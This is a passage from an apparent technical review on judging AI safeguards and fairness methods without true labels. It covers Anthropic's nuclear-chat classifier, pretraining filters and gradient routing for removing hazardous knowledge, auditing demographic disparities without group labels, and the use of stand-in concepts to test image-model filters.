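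The detection rate may also overstate the classifier's performance. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a set of prompts held back until the refinements were finished.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic and found a kind of mistake that the test had not revealed. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. Anthropic concludes that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

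A hypothetical calculation shows how a classifier can get a perfect score and still make such mistakes. Suppose it never flags coursework or medical questions but flags 10% of conversations about nuclear crises in the news. If the synthetic prompts include no news, the measured false alarm rate is zero. If news makes up 1% of benign nuclear conversations in a quiet month, the real rate is 0.1%, and if a crisis raises that share to 30%, the rate is 3%. More prompts of the same kinds would not have exposed the problem, which shows up only if someone thinks to include conversations about the news.

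Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts sent to Claude by some of its own testers, who didn't know about the classifier. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the testers weren't writing for the classifier. But their prompts were also meant to be alarming, whereas someone who wants weapons information has a reason to make each question look like coursework. Anthropic gives no miss rate for real traffic. Estimating one would require people who can recognise a dangerous question to read conversations that the classifier hadn't flagged, which is the kind of sharing that the synthetic prompts were meant to avoid.

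The questions asked during the year of testing that informed the indicators may also have missed whole areas that would matter with a more knowledgeable model. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), co-written by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, warns that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data could acquire nuclear capabilities from it. Conversely, a model without such data may have little to reveal, which could be why testers get nothing dangerous out of it.

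This is a serious objection to using the tests as evidence that Claude is safe, but a weaker objection to the classifier. A request for help with a weapon design is recognisable even if the model can't answer it, and the NNSA's specialists knew what to look for before they worked with Claude. Their knowledge also partly addresses another of the AI Now Institute's concerns, that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets. But the NNSA had to omit from the list any warning signs that were themselves classified, so neither the classifier nor the prompts used to test it could draw on them.

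## Removing hazardous knowledge when much of the data is unlabelled

Monitoring conversations, as Anthropic's nuclear classifier does, leaves dangerous knowledge inside the model. A developer can instead try to train a model that never learns it. In this case, the missing labels are the ones that would show which training documents contain the knowledge. Researchers call these documents *forget data* and the documents worth keeping *retain data*. Language models train on hundreds of millions of documents, so experts can label only a tiny fraction and software has to label the rest.

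### Filtering and its errors

The simplest method is to delete every document that the software flags before training begins, just as the developer of an image model might delete photographs of children. Two numbers describe how well such a filter works:

Precision = flagged documents that carry the knowledge / all flagged documents

Recall = flagged documents that carry the knowledge / all documents that carry it

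Low precision wastes useful text, and low recall lets the knowledge through. Flagging more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology related to bioweapons, using a relatively harmless set of topics as a proxy. They started from scientific papers that experts had selected. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from these papers, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two of them. On a test set of 30,330 documents, it did roughly as follows:

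| | Carries the knowledge | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,600 | 13,500 |
| Kept | 200 | 6,000 |

The filter has a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. It removed 8.42% of the about 410 million documents in the main training data.

The 98% recall measures only how well the keyword list recognises the experts' papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The list had already flagged every web page in the test set, so it could not miss any of them, and the recall figure doesn't cover web pages that convey the same knowledge in other words. The precision figure is also too high for ordinary web text, where the list probably removes six or seven harmless pages for each relevant one. Only 13% of the flagged web pages in the test set carried the knowledge, according to the language model that labelled them.

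A second stage can reduce the number of harmless documents removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier to review the documents flagged by the keyword list and return the harmless ones. In the data for the last phase of the language model's training, this cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. But the classifier reviews only flagged documents, so it can't catch anything the keyword list missed.

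They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on filtered and unfiltered data and gave them two tests. The first was ordinary multiple choice. In the second, the model assigned a probability to each of the four answers without being shown the others, and the most probable answer counted as its choice. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge |
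|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answers were scored separately, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer without reading the question, which removed the easiest shortcuts. The filtered models may have used general biology to rule out wrong answers, or they may have learned some of the hazardous knowledge from documents the filter missed. The unfiltered model didn't know much either, so these scores are weak evidence of what a stronger model would learn from the same filtered data.

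Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. The filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. *Deep Ignorance* therefore recommends combining filtering with other safeguards.

### Labelling words instead of documents

Part of the precision problem comes from deleting whole documents. A news report about a drought may contain one sentence on an infectious disease, and a document filter has to keep or delete the whole report. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) label each token (a word or part of a word) and train only on the harmless ones. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and wanted to remove it while keeping biology.

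Labelling the tokens took little human work. A language model read descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's features and picked out 600 medical ones. Tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features counted as medical, as did neighbouring tokens with weaker activation. A small classifier then learned from these labels and classified the whole training set.

Both kinds of filter became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, replacing the medical tokens with a blank marker raised the error on medical text to that of an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering raised it to that of an ordinary model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute.

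The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens to begin with. When Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They compensated by lowering the threshold for flagging a token, which raises recall but lowers precision. A large enough model can then relearn the harmless material from what remains, though stricter filters made models of any given size worse in all areas.

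### Reserving part of the network

When a filter misses a hazardous document, that document trains the whole model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that tries to limit the damage by controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example's label. Like Sparse Concept Anchoring, it fixes a concept's location before training so that the developer can delete the concept afterwards.

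Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) is a later version, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a few components in every layer for the forget data. In one experiment these were 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units.
2. When an example has a forget label, the model uses all its weights to make a prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
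3. When an example has a retain label, the reserved weights are set to zero during the prediction and only the other weights change. This teaches the model to manage without the reserved part.
4. Unlabelled examples train the whole model in the ordinary way.
5. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

The 2024 version blocked gradients on their way back through the network. This disturbed the training of other weights and still let forget data change some of the shared weights. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted changes at the end.

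### Why unlabelled examples end up in the reserved part

Cloud and colleagues argue that applying gradient routing to labelled examples also affects where the model stores what it learns from unlabelled ones, an effect they call *absorption*. In their view, filtering with the same labels would do nothing about the unlabelled examples.

A toy model shows how deleting a reserved weight can remove most of a fact even when some examples are unlabelled. Suppose a model has fully learned the fact when a shared weight s and a reserved weight r add up to 1. Both start at 0, and each example moves the weights it is allowed to change by the same small fraction of the remaining error, 1 − s − r. If a fifth of the examples are unlabelled, every example moves r but only the unlabelled ones move s, so r grows five times as fast. Training stops at r = 5/6 and s = 1/6, and deleting r leaves a sixth of the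 knowledge. A filter with the same labels would delete the labelled four-fifths of the examples, but the rest would raise s to 1, and the model would still learn the whole fact.

In a real network, the reserved part can also come to specialise in the topic. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that the word "California" could change only the weights feeding one number in the representation. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", even though they had not routed those words.

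Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They gave new, unlabelled stories to a model trained with SGTM on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget data. For each story they computed the relative gradient |∇θ|/|θ|, the size of the gradient for a group of weights divided by the size of those weights. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the shared ones, and the reverse was true for English stories.

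This supports absorption but doesn't fully explain it. The shared weights received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish. If size were all that mattered, the shared weights should have learned a good deal of Spanish from the unlabelled text, but other tests show that they learned little. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters too. The model in this test had also trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows where the Spanish gradients go once the reserved part has specialised, not how well that part specialises when many labels are missing.

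### Hiding some of the Spanish

The main test of missing labels used the same bilingual stories and a model with 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues removed the forget label from varying shares of the Spanish text and call this unlabelled text "undiscovered". When any of the Spanish text was undiscovered, SGTM removed more Spanish from the model than either filtering or the 2024 version of gradient routing. With 1% undiscovered, it removed almost as much as a perfect filter. SGTM also made the model's English somewhat worse, about as good as that of the model trained on filtered data after 80% of its training.

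To measure leakage, they trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found which amount gave the same error on Spanish as SGTM. With 20% of the Spanish undiscovered, the SGTM model had trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after deletion it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. They define leakage as the ratio of the second number to the first, which is about 0.7%. Leakage for a filter is 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns in full from whatever the filter misses.

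Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish undiscovered. This is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny, and two features of the test probably help SGTM. English and Spanish share few words, so a network can separate them more easily than it could separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology. Any rise in the error on Spanish also counts as successful removal, even if it comes from general damage to the model.

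### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The forget data were the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier placed under biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The label errors were natural, since articles on medicine or chemistry also contain biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removes only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

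Each model's error was converted into the compute an ordinary model would need to match it. A loss of 95% means that ordinary training would reach the same error with 5% of the compute. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed in further training to match a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Compute lost, biology | Compute lost, related subjects | Compute lost, general knowledge | Biology tokens to relearn |
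|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The filters improve general knowledge because the compute they save is used to train on more general text. SGTM has a 5% penalty on general knowledge, or 6% by another figure in the same paper.

On this evidence, SGTM is clearly better than the strict filter, because it removes more biology and does less damage to related subjects. The comparison with the weak filter is closer. Shilov and colleagues point out that during training, SGTM has the higher biology error at any given level of related knowledge. But in the finished models, the weak filter removes 95% of biology with a 7% loss on related subjects, while SGTM removes 99% with a 38% loss. A developer who wants to keep medicine might reasonably prefer the weak filter, unless the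 dangerous knowledge is in the last few per cent of biology.

### How long relearning takes

A high error on biology could mean that the knowledge is absent or just hard to reach. Relearning tests help to distinguish the two, because a model that still holds the knowledge should recover it quickly. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with RMU, a method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of the forget data. The RMU model needed only 13 million biology tokens to recover, a seventh of what the SGTM model needed. The SGTM model needed the equivalent of two-thirds of the biology in Wikipedia, which is roughly 137 million tokens by the paper's labels.

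The figures don't show that SGTM removes knowledge more deeply than a filter does. It resisted relearning for as long as the strict filter and only 25 training steps longer than the weak one, out of 350. The SGTM model was also slightly worse in general, which could slow relearning of any kind. When Shilov and colleagues started relearning from partly trained filtered models with the same general error as SGTM's, SGTM took about as long as the weak filter. Its biology error also fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed.

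Filtering is more durable than earlier safeguards, but further training can still undo most of its effect. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted further training on 305 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained without viral proteins regained nearly all the lost performance after training on the missing data, which took only a modest amount of compute. Larger models needed more compute, but even the largest, with 3 billion parameters, needed little.

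Those results apply to someone who already has the missing data. O'Brien and colleagues think assembling it may be the main obstacle, since the proxy dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would require rarer expertise. This obstacle is smaller where the removed data are public and easy to identify.

### Larger models and fewer labels

Developers of large models care most about whether a few missed documents become more or less important as models grow. Shilov and colleagues expect them to become more important for filtering. They cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so a filter would have to become more accurate to remain as effective. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters, since filtering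 with the same imperfect classifier became more effective as models grew. They warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models learn from the few samples the filter misses.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest follow-up to SGTM. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, but trains the shared weights only some of the time. Developers could keep a module on for trusted users and off for everyone else. With complete labels, GRAM performed close to data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods removed more of the unwanted knowledge in larger models.

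Roland and colleagues ran one experiment at 800 million parameters with only half of the training data labelled. With its modules removed, the GRAM model predicted the forget subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. This reproduces SGTM's advantage over filtering on harder subjects and in a model three times as large. It also shows how much knowledge of the forget subjects can remain, although part of the 60% is general language skill that no method should remove. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption but did not test this directly. All their larger runs had complete labels, so those runs don't show whether absorption becomes stronger or weaker above 800 million parameters.

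Other recent work extends the approach. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from a model made of many specialised "experts", a design that SGTM's experiments did not cover. It trains hazardous knowledge into a few removable experts and also trains the other experts without them, so that any hazardous knowledge the others already contain fades. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge. *DETER* (2026) keeps filtering but also trains the model against some of the flagged text, which makes the knowledge harder to relearn. Its experiments used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Documents missed by its filter still train the model as usual.

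None of these models is large enough for a direct test of dangerous abilities. SGTM's results all measure prediction error, which may not reflect what a person could do with the model's help. Biology made up almost 4% of the Wikipedia text, probably far more than the share of hazardous documents in a real training set. With fewer labelled examples, the reserved part of the model may specialise less well.

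Which documents lack labels may matter as much as how many do, as it did with guesses about race. In the bilingual test, the unlabelled Spanish stories were the same kind of text as the labelled ones, which is the easiest case for absorption. A real filter tends to miss documents that differ from those it catches, such as a forum post that describes a laboratory technique in everyday words. The reserved weights might absorb some of these documents, as they did with "Oregon", but others might train mostly the shared weights. The Wikipedia test wouldn't detect this, because the same topic classifier chose its biology test articles and labelled its training data.

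## Checking the result without the true labels

Most studies of label-free methods, unlike the Wikipedia test of SGTM, score their results with true labels. This is a good way to test a method on a benchmark, but a developer without labels can't repeat the test on their own data.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, list 20 methods for data with no demographic information. The studies behind at least 16 of them report measures that require knowing the groups, such as accuracy for the worst-served group. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, argue that needing group labels for testing makes the methods less realistic, because whatever made the labels unavailable for training may also make them unavailable for testing.

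### Settings chosen with hidden labels

Using true labels to choose a model's settings changes the model, while using them only to score the finished model does not. The difference can matter a lot, as it does for Just Train Twice (JTT), which was compared with DAFair earlier. JTT trains a model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model that gives those examples many times the usual weight. Neither step uses group labels, but someone has to choose when to stop training the first model and how much weight to add.

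Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, made these choices once by maximising accuracy for the worst-served group on labelled validation images, and once by maximising average accuracy, which needs no group labels. They did the same for Learning from Failure and for CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss on the worst-predicted share of examples. The table gives the resulting accuracy for the worst-served group.

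| Method | Waterbirds, tuned without group labels | Waterbirds, tuned with them | Celebrities, tuned without group labels | Celebrities, tuned with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without group labels, all three methods did worse than ordinary training, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on the celebrity photographs. The comparison is slightly unfair because Liu and colleagues tuned ordinary training with group labels. Tuning for average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker regularisation. JTT's first model may then learn the minority examples too, and so make few mistakes that could identify them.

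The labelled set can be small. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many. In practice, a set of 119 may be less useful, because the rarest group makes up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images and a random draw of that size would include only one or two of them. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) kept minority groups as rare in the validation data as in training, and found that this made the choice of settings unreliable.

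Other methods differ in how much their settings depend on hidden labels:

| Method | Basis for choosing the settings | True group labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, Learning from Failure | Accuracy for the worst-served group | Yes |
| RNF | Trade-off between fairness and accuracy | Yes |
| ARL | Overall performance | No |
| DAFair | Strongest setting that keeps 97% of the original accuracy | No |
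| GEORGE | Performance on clusters treated as groups | No |

DAFair's rule is easy to apply, but it assumes that a stronger setting is fairer. Iskander and colleagues had no way to check this assumption without labels, and it doesn't hold for every method. For example, H-SAL widened the gender gap on Stack Overflow.

Another option is to tune on guessed groups. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2023) introduces Antigone, which trains an ordinary model and treats the validation examples that model gets wrong as the disadvantaged group and the rest as the advantaged group. As with guessed race, random errors in the guesses shrink every measured disparity by the same factor, and more errors shrink it further. The measured disparities are therefore too small, but they still rank the candidate settings correctly,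 which is all that tuning requires.

The distance between the average image in each set shrinks by the same factor. Antigone therefore tries many ordinary models and keeps the one whose two average images are furthest apart, since its sets should be the cleanest.

| Method and data | Worst-served group, no group labels | Tuned on guessed groups | Tuned on true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, celebrities | 38.7% (ordinary training) | 68.1% | 78.6% |
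| AFR, celebrities | 41% (ordinary training) | 81% | 82% |
| ARL, income | 54.2% (ARL's own rule) | 65.9% | 66.8% |

AFR retrains only a model's last layer, giving more weight to examples that the model predicts badly. With AFR and ARL, guessed groups did nearly as well as true ones, but on benchmarks where an ordinary model's mistakes are known to follow the attribute. If a model mostly failed on badly lit photographs, Antigone would choose settings that help with bad lighting, and a large distance between the groups' average images would wrongly suggest success.

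Methods like JTT must stop training the first model at the right moment. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) removes this setting by letting the model finish training and then applying a fixed disturbance to every image. Predictions for images that fit the shortcut tend to stay the same, because one shared rule produces them. The model has fitted the exceptions one by one, so its predictions for them change more easily. Giving the exceptions more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true labels.

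### Bounds from separate datasets

A developer can sometimes limit how large a disparity could be without knowing anyone's group. Suppose 30% of a lender's applicants belong to a group and the lender approves 50% of all applicants. If g is the approval rate in the group and h the rate among everyone else, then

0.3g + 0.7h = 0.5

The group's approval rate, g, could be anything from 0% to 100%. At g = 0%, h is 71%, and at g = 100%, h is 29%. The gap g − h is therefore between −71 and +71 percentage points, and bounds this wide provide almost no information.

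A fact recorded in both the lender's files and a public dataset can narrow this range. Suppose that fact is occupation, and the lender has 1,000 applicants in two occupations:

| Occupation | Applicants | Group members, from public data | Approved, from the lender's files | Approved group members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 50 | 450 | 0 to 50 |
| Second | 500 | 250 | 50 | 0 to 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 500 | 0 to 100 |

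The lender has approved at most 100 of the 300 group members, or 33%, which would mean it approved 400 of the 700 others, or 57%. The gap must therefore lie between −71 and −24 points, so the group is at a disadvantage. The range is narrower than before because occupation is closely related to both group membership and approval. If both occupations had the same group share and approval rate, the range would not have narrowed.

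*Beyond Internal Data*, the study of separate data sources discussed earlier, tested this approach in simulations with three yes-or-no facts: one known only to the lender, one found only in public data, and one in both. Three such facts can combine in eight ways. The two datasets give six independent equations for the probabilities of these combinations, so two probabilities remain free. The study tried up to 10,000 pairs of values for these two and computed the disparity for each pair.

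Across 25,000 simulated cases, including many where the two datasets didn't quite match, the range always contained the true gap. But it was 57 points wide on average, so a typical lender could not distinguish a serious disadvantage from none. Using the average of all the possible values as a single estimate gave errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. Those errors averaged only 0.2 points because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out across the random simulated populations, and a lender with one population can't rely on that.

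Even a wide range can be enough to answer a yes-or-no question. On real income data, the study compared how often a model gave women and men the favourable prediction. Every possible ratio of the two rates fell under 0.8, the level below which US employment regulators suspect discrimination. More shared facts would narrow the range further, but the computation grows exponentially with their number.

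### Counting a group without identifying its members

Bounds require no assumption about how group membership and outcomes are related within an occupation. Quantification requires more assumptions but gives a single estimate of what share of a set of people belongs to a group, without having to classify any of them reliably.

Suppose a classifier labels a share t of the group's members and a share f of everyone else as belonging to the group. If the true share is p, the classifier labels a share q = tp + f(1 − p) of all the people in the set. Solving for p gives

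p = (q − f) / (t − f)

For guessed race among North Carolina voters, t was 0.65 and f was 0.07 for Black voters. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 applicants and rejects 1,000, and a classifier with these error rates labels 186 of the approved and 302 of the rejected as Black. The formula gives true shares of 20% and 40%:

| | Black, approved | Black, rejected | Black approval rate | Gap with everyone else |
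|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 186 | 302 | 38% | −16 points |
| Corrected count | 200 | 400 | 33% | −24 points |

The correction fails if the error rates differ between approved and rejected applicants. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 4% of the approved applicants who aren't Black and 11% of the rejected ones, perhaps because both the classifier and the lender rely on neighbourhood. The overall rate is still 7%, but the corrected gap is −34 points when the true gap is −24. To avoid this, the lender can measure the error rates separately for approved and rejected applicants, which requires labelled examples from both groups.

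*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) applied quantification to this problem, comparing six methods under five kinds of difficulty, such as populations that change over time. Quantification measured differences in approval rates better than earlier methods did. Two of the six methods estimated the disparity precisely while classifying individuals poorly. This helps protect privacy, because a lender can measure its approval gap with a classifier that is nearly useless for inferring any one applicant's race.

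The correction formula recovers the group's share even when the classifier reveals very little about any one person, as when it labels 55% of the group and 45% of everyone else as members. But dividing by t − f = 0.1 multiplies the sampling error by ten, so the lender needs data on many more people. Someone still has to provide labelled examples to train the classifier and measure t and f, although these can come from another dataset.

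### Labels held by someone else

A company can also leave the true labels with a third party. It submits its model's decisions, and the third party, which knows each person's group, returns only the disparity. Kenfack and colleagues describe how a company can use these disparity scores to choose between models, which would also solve the tuning problem.

The scores can reveal the labels. Suppose the company changes one applicant's decision from rejection to approval and requests the scores again. If the group's approval rate rises relative to everyone else's, the applicant belongs to the group. The third party can limit the number of requests or add noise to its answers, though this makes the results less precise.

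Encryption can remove the need for a trusted third party. Blind Justice, one scheme that Kenfack and colleagues describe, splits each person's label between the company and a regulator. In a simplified version, each applicant sends one digit to the company and another to the regulator. The applicant picks the first digit at random, then chooses the second so that the sum of the two ends in 1 for group members and 0 for others.

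| Approved applicant | In the group? | Company's digit | Regulator's digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (1) | 7 | 4 |
| B | No (0) | 2 | 8 |
| C | Yes (1) | 9 | 2 |
| Last digit of the total | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Each party holds only random-looking digits. They each add up their own column and exchange the totals, which are 8 and 4. These sum to 12, and the last digit, 2, is the number of approved applicants who belong to the group. A real system uses much larger numbers so that the count can exceed nine. The scheme protects people only if the company and the regulator don't share their individual digits with each other.

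People who trust neither party can randomise their own answers. Suppose everyone gives the wrong answer with probability 25%. A single answer is then only weak evidence about a person. The errors are random by design, so the quantification formula works with t = 0.75 and f = 0.25, but the company needs at least four times as many people for the same precision.

These are mostly research proposals. Kenfack and colleagues note that it is hard to find a trusted party with demographic data useful for many different tasks. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary schemes need high response rates, that legal and administrative costs are substantial, and that every additional organisation holding the data is a security risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does provide this kind of service, supplying data and infrastructure for auditing face recognition systems. Its tests measure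 how a system performs on the institute's own data, which may not represent the people a particular customer uses it on.

### How many labelled people an audit needs

The simplest alternative is to ask a sample of people to state their group. The size of this sample limits how small a disparity the company can detect. If N people answer, a share s of them belong to the group and approval rates are near 50%, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.5/√(N s(1 − s)). For an 80% chance of detecting a gap with the usual 5% significance test, the true gap has to be about 2.8 times that:

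Smallest detectable gap ≈ 1.4 / √(N s(1 − s))

| People with labels | Group is 50% of the sample | Group is 30% | Group is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 points | 31 points | Too few members |
| 1,000 | 9 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| 100,000 | 0.9 points | 1.0 points | 2.0 points |

An audit of 1,000 people that finds no significant gap may have missed a gap of several percentage points, or of nearly 20 points if one group is small. Gaps in error rates are even harder to detect because they must be measured on only part of the sample. For example, only the surgeons in the sample can be used to compare how often a model recognises female and male surgeons.

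This also explains how 119 images could be enough to tune JTT. Good and bad settings differed by more than 20 points, which is large enough to detect even in a small sample. But 119 images were too few to tell whether the chosen model still had a gap of five points.

### Testing for leakage

Bounds and quantification measure disparities in a model's decisions, but they don't measure leakage, which is how much the model's representation reveals about group membership. A lender can approve every racial group at the same rate while the representation still reveals everyone's race. Detecting this requires a probe, which needs data on some people whose representation and group are both known.

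The probe needs labels for training and more labels for scoring. A BERT representation has 768 numbers, so with 500 labelled people a linear probe can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. An auditor therefore has to measure the probe's accuracy on new people. With 1,000 new people, half from each group, the auditor can reliably distinguish an accuracy of about 54% from guessing, but distinguishing 52% takes about 4,900 people. Even then, a probe trained on 500 people may miss a pattern that someone with 50,000 labels would find.

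An auditor can use guessed labels to train a probe. If a probe trained on guessed race predicts the stated race of a small group of volunteers better than chance, the representation leaks race, however poor the guesses were. If the probe does no better than chance, the auditor learns much less, because it may have learned to predict only the guesses.

Scoring the probe on guessed labels too shows only whether it can predict the guess. In the earlier example of an eraser fitted to guessed race, no linear probe could predict the guess, but 60% of the representation's covariance with true race remained. Disparities measured using guesses have the same limit. Shao and colleagues caution that the display names and countries in their benchmark are proxies, not definitive signs of anyone's identity.

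## Judging capabilities that evaluators may not or cannot test

A lender can usually check a substitute for race labels by asking some of its customers their race, but a developer cannot directly test whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material, because a successful test would create an illegal image. Tests of dangerous biology could themselves cause harm, and some abilities are hard to test because the model is better at the task than the people grading it. In these cases, evaluators test something harmless instead, examine the model's internal activity without letting it produce anything, or rely on a judge weaker than the model.

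### Testing with a harmless concept

Child-safety organisations advise developers to remove pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual content, because an image model can combine things it learned separately, even if abuse images have been removed. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested whether this advice works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025, accepted for the 2026 IEEE security conference). They could not lawfully try to produce the forbidden images, so they tested a *stand-in concept*, a lawful and harmless substitute, which was "child wearing glasses".

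To find a good filter, they first compared more than 20 automatic detectors on pictures that people had labelled. On a set of about 10,000 pictures of people, the best detector found 93.9% of those showing a child. It also flagged 35% of the pictures without one, so only about a third of the flagged pictures showed a child. In a dataset of billions of images, it would still miss millions of pictures of children.

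The team then trained image models from scratch on two public datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million captioned images. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on those left after filtering, which removed about 27%. Both models had the same starting weights, settings and order of data, so the filter accounts for any systematic difference between them. The team estimated that the filter missed about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and about 519,000 in the larger one.

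Human raters judged whether the resulting images showed a child wearing glasses. If a share r of a model's images show this, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty as the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95%. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts with the smaller dataset and 9 with the larger, only a few more than the unfiltered models. A model that needs 12 attempts has a success rate of about 22%.

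The filter did change what the models learned. Raters were less confident that the images showed a child, and the average apparent age of the children rose from between 7 and 8 to about 15, which a yes-or-no score doesn't measure. But Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection for models available only through a company's interface, and none for models whose weights anyone can download.

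Filtering also reduced some of the models' general ability. It made the model trained on the larger dataset worse at producing playgrounds. Both filtered models made mothers look older, and the one trained on the larger dataset more often depicted women as paintings or in other stylised forms. Filtering with a detector that had fewer false alarms removed some of these side effects but introduced others. Linear erasers cause the same kind of damage when the unwanted information is correlated with something useful.

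### What the stand-in must share with the target

A simple calculation shows what these results say about the forbidden images. Let c be the share of attempts in which a model depicts a child, and g the share of those in which it also adds glasses, so that the success rate is c × g. For the forbidden images, g gives way to some other share x, which nobody may measure. Filtering changes the three numbers to c′, g′ and x′. The experiment measures the ratio on the left, and the developer wants the one on the right:

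c′g′ / cg  and  c′x′ / cx

The ratios are equal exactly when g′/g = x′/x. The stand-in can be easier or harder to produce than the target, but filtering has to weaken the model's grasp of the second element by the same proportion for both.

Suppose filtering cuts c from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves g at 0.9. The success rate for the stand-in falls from 0.72 to 0.36. If filtering also leaves x unchanged, the success rate for the target halves too, whatever x is. But the number of attempts needed depends on x. After filtering, a 95% chance of success takes 7 attempts for the stand-in, but if x is 0.05, the target's success rate is 0.02 and it takes 149. The study's comparison between filtered and unfiltered models is therefore more likely to hold for the real case than its figure of 12 attempts.

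Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child. They acknowledge that abuse material is more complex and that they can't confirm their assumption. Their test images show the faces of clothed people. A developer might also remove sexual content from the training data, which would reduce the model's knowledge of that content but not of glasses, so testing with glasses would make the combined defence look weaker than it is. The study's firmest result is that current filters do not stop a model from learning to depict children, the element that the glasses test shares with abuse material.

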